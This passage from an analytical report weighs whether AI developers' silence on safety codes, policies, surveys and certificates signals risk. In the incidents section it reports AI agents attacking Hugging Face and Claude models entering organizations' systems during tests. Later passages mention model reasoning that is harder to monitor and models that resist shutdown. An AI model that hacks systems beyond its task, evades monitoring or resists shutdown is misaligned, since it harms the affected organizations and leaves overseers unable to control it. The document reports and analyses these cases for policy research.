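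The safety requests fit the Commission's warning to non-signatories less well. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission did not send them to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some. On her account, a company could avoid a request by having already talked to the AI Office, which a non-signatory could also do. The Commission did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not answer when the news site Euractiv asked whether they had received requests.

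In mid-October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Both companies faced these questions even though they had signed every chapter of the code. It is unclear from the reports whether the requests were part of the August batch. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analyzing the replies.

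On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the two companies had been reporting incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

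By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In the November follow-up, Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that formal investigations were possible.

These events don't show whether the Commission has carried out its warning, because it has not published how many requests each developer received. Meta may have faced more questions than its rivals in private, but the most persistent public questions went to two signatories that stood out for a series of security incidents.

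Signing the code may also matter less than it first appears. Mätzler writes that the requests show that the AI Office expects every provider to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, a developer that refuses to sign still has to meet the code in substance. Refusing would then save it little work, which makes a purely financial motive less plausible.

### Incidents at signatories and at Meta

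If refusing to sign the code were a sign of high risk, we might expect Meta to have had more accidents than the signatories. There is some evidence to test this, because several companies lost control of AI agents in 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs or using websites.

At a meeting of the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen named four developers with such incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She also mentioned independent organizations that evaluate models.

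| Developer | Chapters signed | Incidents reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test |
| Anthropic | All three | Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during tests |
| Google | All three | Virkkunen named Google DeepMind |
| Meta | None | Virkkunen named Meta, and Borak reports hacking by a Meta model |

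With Meta as the only non-signatory, comparing the incidents of signatories and non-signatories can't show much in either direction. The signatories have the better-documented failures, including the most serious one described here, the attack on Hugging Face, so a simple count would suggest that signing is the bad sign. Of the eight large developers compared earlier, Virkkunen named four, including Meta, and did not name Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI. Meta would have had an even chance of being among the four even if incidents had nothing to do with signing.

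The figures also depend on which developers looked for incidents. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three cases, Hardwareluxx reports. That is about one case in every 47,000 runs, and a developer that never searched would have reported none. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to an official in a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

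The number of publicly known incidents depends on how many happen, what share the developer or a victim detects, and what share of those becomes public. Suppose a careful developer has four incidents, detects three and publishes all three, while a careless one has ten, detects two and publishes one. The careful developer then appears three times as dangerous, although it had fewer than half as many incidents. Signing the code could widen this gap in known incidents if it leads a company to search harder for incidents or report more of them.

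Testing creates a further bias. OpenAI's attack began in an exercise that measured how well models exploit software flaws, and Anthropic's three cases also occurred during security tests. A developer that ran no such tests could not have had this kind of accident, but its customers would know less about what its models could do.

The AI Act's scope may limit what the Commission learns from these cases. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think it therefore does not cover the incidents. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Act begins to apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. Unlike Meta, which has not signed the code, a signatory that disputes this reading still has its promise under the code to consider.

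A fair comparison would require searching for incidents in the same way at every developer and counting them relative to the number of tests and the amount of use. In November, the Commission sent questions about numbers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless it also asks Meta, the answers will add to the known incidents of two signatories and leave Meta's record as incomplete as before.

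## Developers that did not publish safety information

Publishing a safety document costs a developer much less than an audit. The developer can write the document itself, choose when to release it and leave out trade secrets. Several outside groups also list which developers have published and which haven't, so a failure to disclose is easier to notice here than in most markets. If unraveling happens anywhere in AI, we expect to see it in published safety information.

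### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish a frontier safety policy, and four more joined them later. Such a policy explains how a company will test its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if the risk is too high.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published the policy they had promised a year and a half earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to June 2026, names two signatories that still had no published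 policy, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had never signed, also had none.

An innocent explanation is harder to find for Mistral and Z.ai than for Alibaba and DeepSeek, because a company that promises a policy presumably knows what one is and thinks it can write one. Still, Mistral's leaders may see little point in a policy rather than have something to hide, since the Future of Life Institute reports that they consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. An observer who takes those risks seriously should still count that attitude against Mistral, because a company that doesn't believe in a danger is unlikely to guard against it.

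The twelve published policies also differ a good deal. According to METR, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection. Only eight specify when the company would stop developing a model. An observer who checks only whether a policy exists will give the least detailed policy as much credit as the most detailed.

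### How the Transparency Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader measure that scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it after release.

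A company gets one point for each item it discloses in enough detail, whether the content is alarming or reassuring. For some items, a company can also earn the point by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the business partner that does. This lets companies without evidence distinguish themselves from companies that are hiding it, which they could not do in Dye's model.

Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by about ten points.

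The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies were most secretive about their training data. On average, they disclosed 15% of the items on the data's properties, such as its size and languages, and about a quarter of the items on computing power and on how much people use the model. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model's abilities, even though a model may do well on a test only because it saw the questions in training.

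Many of these items have little to do with safety, but some cover how companies test their models. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help an injured customer sue.

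### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but much of that drop comes from changes in method. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often making them stricter. For instance, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but now it must state which abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

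Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered the Index for the first time, and all four scored below the average. Only seven companies wrote their own reports, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search public sources for the other six. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal information that outsiders could not have found.

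The fairest comparison uses the nine companies that appear in both editions. Seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, and AI21 Labs also fell slightly. Without AI21 Labs, the average fall was about six points, a third of the headline figure. The six-point average still includes the effect of the stricter indicators.

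Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power. Its report on o3, a newer model, also said much less than it had said before about how its staff and software catch people who misuse its models. Meta listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

### Why the scores are hard to square with unraveling

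If unraveling had worked, companies that published in 2024 would have kept publishing, because an audience that notices a company has stopped should suspect bad news. Companies with low scores would also have caught up, since the Index names every company and IBM has shown that near-complete disclosure is possible.

Greater legal and commercial risks could explain part of the decline in disclosure. Several developers are defending copyright lawsuits, which makes it risky to describe their training data. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods, and Anthropic gave a similar commercial reason for leaving 27 items undisclosed. IBM may have fewer secrets that rivals want to copy. These reasons explain why developers withhold information about data and computing power without implying that a model is dangerous. They are less convincing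 for the results of risk tests, which a developer can usually summarize without revealing how it built the model.

Developers probably also withhold safety information because they gain little from publishing it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, took places four to eight in the ranking of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. These companies seem content to stay near the average, unlike the safest developer in the five-developer example, which disclosed to set itself apart from it.

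Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes transparency, and less on industry-wide incentives. If so, a low score is better evidence of a company's priorities than of its risk. Those priorities can also vary by type of disclosure. IBM leads the Index by a wide margin but is not among the twelve companies that METR lists as having published a frontier safety policy.

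Companies could also avoid a low score by declining to take part. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and ten of them neither sent a report nor received a score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit a company that sells to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The researchers scored Anthropic and xAI without a report because those two companies were too important to leave out, so whether a company could avoid a score by not taking part depended partly on its importance.

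### Models released without risk results

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Customers need it most on the day of release, when they are deciding whether to use the model. By the Index's standard, developers released nine of the 13 models without publishing risk results, including Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

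The standard requires a developer to test for risks before release and to publish the results at release, so a missing point does not show which of the two it failed to do. This ambiguity protects silent firms in Dye's model, but it should protect a frontier developer much less. Google, Meta and xAI can all afford to test their models, and releasing a powerful model without testing it risks other people's safety. An observer should therefore raise their estimate of the danger in either case, though withholding a bad result is worse than not testing.

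The three developers fared differently afterward. Among the six companies that all three editions scored, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025. It then began to disclose more. In a revised safety policy, Meta promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, along with tests of whether it does. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, ranked Google DeepMind third, and moved xAI down from fourth to seventh. Neither index tracks sales, so these rankings don't show whether any customer left because of a missing report.

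### Companies that did not answer a survey

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent the nine developers in its index 35 questions about matters they rarely disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Five replied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the other four, which made their silence easy to notice.

Answering the institute's survey is one of 37 indicators, and seven outside experts decide how much weight to give each one, so a company does not fail just for refusing to answer. Z.ai answered and got a D in the category that includes this indicator, the same grade as Alibaba and xAI, which did not answer. Refusing can still lower a company's grades in other categories, because it leaves the experts with less evidence.

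| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Published a safety policy | Answered the survey | Current harms grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Yes | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | F | F |
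| DeepSeek | No | No | No | D- | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F | F |

The overall grades partly depend on how much developers disclose, so they can't show whether silent developers are riskier. The "current harms" grade is better because it draws on outside groups' safety tests of the models and on known incidents. Three of the four developers that got a D- or an F for current harms had not answered the survey, compared with one of the other five. Not answering was 3.75 times as common among developers with poor grades, while not publishing a safety policy was only 1.25 times as common.

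These ratios are based on nine companies. If xAI had answered, the ratio of 3.75 would have been 2.5. The experts also knew which companies had replied when they gave the grades. Present harms may also be a poor predictor of catastrophic risk. Still, the figures suggest that a missing policy is weaker evidence of how a model behaves than we might expect.

The index has not had a clear effect on which companies answer its survey. Five of eight companies answered the previous survey (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine answered in 2026. xAI had answered before and then stopped, so at least one other company must have started. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models,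 many of which anyone can download and modify. Z.ai, which also releases models this way, did answer the survey.

Giving an automatic F to every company that doesn't reply might not bring in many more replies. Of the companies that didn't reply, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral already got an F overall, so the rule would have lowered only Alibaba's grade. It works best on companies that expect a decent grade, and most of those already reply.

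Some companies that answered gave unflattering information. OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, but it still ranked second, ahead of every company that did not answer.

### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this disclosure mandatory. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

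Before 2026, an observer had to guess why a developer had no published framework. A developer covered by the law that still has none is now breaking it, just as a missing hygiene card is itself an offense in Los Angeles. A regulator can therefore act without first deciding why the developer did not publish.

The duty to publish also makes publication a weaker sign of care, because careless developers have to publish too. Observers must therefore compare what the frameworks contain. xAI has published a framework, for example, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure in it that links crossing a risk threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

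A developer must comply with its own framework, which may tempt it to promise less. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger limit. The institute links some of these changes to competition and none to the law. Critics could see the pledges weaken only because the companies had published them. Mistral has never published a safety policy, so critics have no earlier version to compare with a later one.

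The duty does not cover smaller developers, and large ones can ignore a survey or withhold most of the information covered by the Transparency Index. Readers still have to interpret a developer's silence where disclosure is voluntary.

### What a published report can leave out

Unraveling requires verifiable information, but outsiders can't check most published safety reports. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

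A report can also mislead without containing anything false. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that a developer can meet the requirements of the EU code while disclosing little, because the code lets the developer decide what is relevant. One example comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When testers ask a model to do something dangerous and it refuses, they can't tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI chose to count such refusals as if the model had completed the task, which may overstate how dangerous the model is.

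Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 50. Under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, the developer would report a dangerous success rate of 80%. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report 30% from the same test. Both developers would be reporting honestly, but a reader who compared the figures without knowing the rules would think the more cautious developer had the more dangerous model.

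The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model and published the problem, which gave critics something to object to. A rival with the same problem could leave it out, and readers who didn't know to look for it wouldn't notice. Milgrom's skeptical buyer would assume the worst about a missing result only if the buyer knew to expect that result. Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgments. Readers could then check each report against the list to see which choices the developer had not explained.

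## Certificates, business customers and investors

Developers would have more reason to prove that their models are safe if the people who pay for AI rewarded them for it. Many companies won't buy software until the supplier shows them an outside audit. But the common audits cover data security, management procedures or a single product. A developer could pass all of them and still sell a model that makes a catastrophe more likely.

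### What three certificates cover

SOC 2 is a report on how a company protects the data and systems its customers depend on. An independent accountant examines controls such as limits on who can open customer files and procedures for responding to a break-in. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A bank that sends its customers' records to an AI developer has good reason to want a SOC 2 report. But the accountant does not examine what the developer's models can do, such as whether they would help someone attack a power grid.

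ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to manage AI risks. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. The standard also sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer could follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

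AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, combined with BSI's audit of the company's controls. According to arc42's *AIUC-1*, the standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and is the commercial initiative of one small company, AIUC. AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

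Of the three, AIUC-1 comes closest to a safety test because it involves testing the AI itself. But the tested agent might only handle refund requests, and passing is little evidence of what other people could do with the model behind it. The agent's seller may also have bought that model from another developer.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Protection of customers' data and systems | Procedures for managing AI risks | An AI agent and the controls around it |
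| Who oversees the auditors | The American accountants' professional body | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Do outsiders test the AI? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it measure catastrophic risk? | No | No | No |

At least six large developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these differ in scope. IBM says its certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. According to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, OpenAI claims on its security page that its certificate covers its consumer and business products and models.

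| Developer | Named holder or scope | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Anthropic |
| IBM | Management system for Granite language models | IBM |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | Bright Defense |
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services, its cloud business | CEPA |
| Google | Google Cloud | CEPA |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | CEPA |

A certificate for a cloud business may not cover the laboratory that trains the company's models. For example, Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, but Google DeepMind develops it.

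CEPA's list does not include Meta, xAI or Mistral. The list comes from an article and may be incomplete, so an observer should ask a company which certificates it holds before concluding that it has declined certification. SOC 2 is even harder to check from outside, because companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

A developer may also have little use for a certificate. If customers download its model and run it on their own servers, the developer never receives their data, so a SOC 2 report on the developer would do little to reassure them.

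Lacking one of these certificates is therefore weak evidence of catastrophic risk. Suppose that 10% of high-risk developers and 8% of low-risk ones have no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so an observer who learned that a developer had no certificate would raise their estimate of the probability that it is high-risk from 20% to only 24%. A large developer that applied and failed would be more worrying, because it would have shown that it can't run procedures that at least six of its peers run.

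### When customers insist on a certificate

A company's purchasing department can turn away every AI supplier without a certificate, as many American insurers do with hospitals that lack credentials.

The uniform model shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a developer without a certificate loses sales worth L, measured on the same scale as the cost c, whatever anyone believes about its safety. The threshold becomes:

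s* − c = s*/2 − L, so s* = 2(c − L)

At a certification cost of c = 0.1, a purchasing requirement with L = 0.06 reduces the share of developers that abstain from 20% to 8%. If L is 0.1 or more, all developers certify, even if every customer ignores safety scores. Without a purchasing requirement, no developer certified at this cost once more than 80% of the audience was inattentive.

The formula assumes that any developer can get a certificate. If the certificate has a pass mark and developers lose many sales without it, those without one will mostly be those that cannot pass. Lacking a certificate is then strong evidence, but only about what the certificate measures. For example, a bank that insists on SOC 2 will push its suppliers to improve their data security but will not affect how they test their models for biological weapons risks.

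For a developer with many large customers, L could easily exceed the price of an audit. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. Losing 20 of them would cost at least $20 million a year, as much as the fees and staff time in the earlier hypothetical audit. A developer that earns most of its money from advertising or cheap subscriptions has much less to lose, so skipping an audit is weaker evidence that it would fail one.

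Bright Defense claims in the title of its article that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a requirement for vendors. The company sells compliance services, so it benefits if readers believe this. One example in the article is Amazon's announcement that it had been certified, which quotes an executive at the software company Snowflake who said certified services gave Snowflake confidence in its supplier. The quotation shows that Snowflake welcomed the certificate, but it might have stayed with Amazon anyway.

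### Experiments with labels

When customers can buy whatever they like, a certificate affects sales only if it changes what they think or do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. One group saw no label. The others saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

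The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.15 and 0.11. These effects are small. If trust follows a normal distribution, a difference of 0.18 means that a random person who saw no label has about a 55% chance of trusting the system more than a random person who saw the warning, where 50% would mean no effect. The warnings also had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

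These people saw a warning, whereas a customer looking at an uncertified model has to notice that a certificate is missing, so we might expect an even smaller response. The experiment did not test this directly, since no group learned that rival systems held a certificate and this one did not. A direct test would need to show people several products, give certificates to all but one, and vary whether a notice pointed out the missing certificate.

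Earlier research on whether positive labels increase trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites work from 2008 and 2024 that found no effect; the 2024 work tested AI certification labels. It also cites a 2016 study by Kim and colleagues in which a seal for online shops increased trust and eased customers' concerns. The paper describes a possible "tipping point", where a label raises trust in a system that people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it enough. A famous developer might therefore gain less from a certificate than an unknown one, and have less reason to apply, even if it is no riskier.

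The issuer seems to matter as well. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many participants liked the idea of a central body issuing AI labels. Some worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users, though professional buyers are better able to interpret them. Interviews show only what people say they would value.

### Sales after the 2026 incidents

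Sales figures record what customers did but are hard to connect to safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, at the start of the third quarter. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% that quarter to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards, and that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. The developer with the most serious known incident therefore appears to have had the better quarter, but this doesn't establish that customers don't care about risk.

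thezvi gives other explanations. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. Customers may have cared about OpenAI's incident and still bought more from it because its product had improved. thezvi also mentions problems over how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model. If those problems cost it sales, customers were responding to a risk, but one that affected them directly.

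Rapid growth can also hide the loss of customers. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, even though the group included those who had left. Suppose ten customers each spent $10 last year. One leaves because of a safety incident, and the other nine now spend $100 each. Total spending rises from $100 to $900, so retention is 900% even though a tenth of the customers left.

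To measure the effect of an incident, a researcher would have to compare similar customers who did and did not know about it, or find out why individual contracts ended. Customers might still respond differently to a missing certificate than to an incident. OpenAI had signed the EU code and claimed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so its customers could not have been punishing it for refusing either one.

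### Harms that fall on other people

A customer that notices and fully understands a certificate may still have little reason to pay for it. Suppose a bank can choose between a certified model and an uncertified one, and the uncertified model's developer has an extra 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected extra harm to the world is $1 billion a year.

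If the bank would suffer 1/100,000 of that damage, its share of the expected harm is $10,000. But its choice barely changes the risk. If the bank accounts for 1/10,000 of the developer's sales, and the risk grows in proportion to sales, switching to the certified model reduces the expected harm to the world by $100,000. The bank's share of that benefit is $1, so a bank considering only its own interests would buy the uncertified model if that saved it $2.

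We can add this to the uniform model. Let e be the share of the benefit from safety that goes to the people who pay for the model. Their willingness to pay for a safer model shrinks by the same factor, so e takes the place of the attentive share a in the formula for inattention:

s* = 2c/e

At c = 0.1, nobody certifies if customers receive less than a fifth of the benefit. A notice on the page where customers buy the model would help inattentive customers, but it would add nothing for those who already know about the danger to other people.

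Some customers bear more of the harm than the bank does. A hospital that uses a model to advise patients could have to pay for its mistakes, and a company whose AI agent damages a supplier's systems may lose that supplier. A government is responsible for everyone in its country, so it has more reason than a private buyer to demand evidence about catastrophic risk before buying a model for its own offices. Customers may also care about other people for moral reasons, or fear bad publicity. These motives are compatible with the calculation, but a certificate that depends on customers' conscience will bring in less money than one that protects their own data.

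The unraveling argument assumes that an audience wants safer models and will pay for any improvement. For catastrophic risk, that assumption fits the public much better than it fits customers, and most of the public does not buy directly from frontier developers. A developer may therefore skip a good catastrophic-risk audit because nobody would pay it more for passing. Safe and risky developers both have this motive, so skipping the audit is weaker evidence of high risk.

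### Insurers

Insurers have a stronger financial interest in a developer's safety, because they pay when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer without a certificate has a 3% chance each year of causing $100 million in insured damage, while a similar developer with one has a 1% chance. The fair premiums are $3 million and $1 million, so the certificate saves its holder $2 million a year if the insurer believes these figures.

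Insurance limits weaken this incentive for the worst accidents. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a catastrophe does $1 trillion of damage, the insurer pays for a thousandth of the damage and will base the premium on that share. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

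Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. They are already drafting broad AI exclusions while selling separate AI policies, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A broad exclusion gives a developer no reason to get certified, because the insurer pays nothing either way. But it may make business customers more demanding, since they must cover AI losses themselves if their own policies exclude them.

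The National Law Review compares this with insurance against cyberattacks. At first, ordinary policies covered such losses without mentioning them. Insurers then added increasingly specific exclusions and eventually sold dedicated policies. If AI insurance develops similarly, insurers selling dedicated policies will need to tell careful developers from careless ones. Otherwise they would have to charge everyone an average premium, and careful developers might go without cover, just as owners of good cars leave the market in Akerlof's model. Insurers could ask for certificates to prevent this, but existing ones would help mainly with ordinary losses such as data theft.

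### Investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, applying to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to describe its main risks in such a filing, so investors don't have to interpret silence as they would with a voluntary certificate. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks among the filing's 335, compared with 38 among more than 250 in the filing by Anthropic's rival SpaceX.

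The longer list is poor evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Investors may sue over a danger a company left out, so safe and risky companies both produce long lists. Anthropic's list includes models that resist shutdown or develop too fast for the company to evaluate, but a rival with the same problems might have described them more briefly.

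The filing is also written for people who might lose money on the shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that it includes little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. A listing is not a form of certification either. According to the filing's cover, no regulator has approved the shares or checked that the document is accurate and adequate.

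According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. In the filing, Anthropic also presents AI that helps to build better AI as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. In thezvi's view, the company plays down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety. Investors who want growth may prefer to hear this, so a developer that sells shares has a reason to sound less cautious than it is.

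OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). This shouldn't count as a refusal to disclose, because American rules let companies get the regulator's comments in private first but require them to publish the documents before they sell any shares.

Investors were keen to buy Anthropic's shares. The company sold 980 million shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, up 17%, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows. According to The Korea Times, investors worried mainly about whether future profits will justify the enormous cost of computing infrastructure.

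The successful sale doesn't show that investors ignore safety, because the price might have been higher without the risks. It also doesn't show how investors would treat a company that abstains, because Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has signed the whole EU code. Several companies that bought another $26 billion of shares privately, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, sell chips or computing power to AI developers. They could profit from Anthropic's growth as suppliers even if the shares did badly, so their purchases are not an independent judgment of its safety.

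Investors may also see little difference between a safe developer and a risky one if an accident would hurt the whole industry. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year and a fifth has a 5% chance. If any accident would reduce the value of all five by the same amount, investors in any of them have about a 9% chance of that loss each year. Moving money from the riskiest developer to a safer one would not reduce that chance. In practice, the developer at fault would probably lose more value than the others, which gives investors some reason to ask which developer is safest.

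The worst outcomes affect investment choices least, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does to others. thezvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and points out that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor may personally fear that outcome and still have no reason to consider it when choosing between them.

An event study could test whether investors penalize abstention. It compares the change in a company's share price on the day of some news with the change predicted from the whole market's movement. Meta's announcement on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code seems a natural case, but the effect could easily be too small to detect. Even if investors became certain that a company worth $1.5 trillion, with annual sales of $160 billion, would be fined 3% of its sales, the $4.8 billion fine would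 be about 0.3% of the company's value. Shares in large technology companies often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason. A larger fall would still be ambiguous, since investors might expect conflict with regulators without believing that Meta's models were more dangerous.

Anthropic's shares may offer a better test in future. Anthropic earns its money from AI, whereas Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so news that Anthropic had failed an audit or given up a certificate should affect its share price more clearly.

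## US federal testing agreements and the White House accord

Governments can ask for access to a model before its release, which customers and investors rarely get. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined in May 2026.

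By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so evaluators can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

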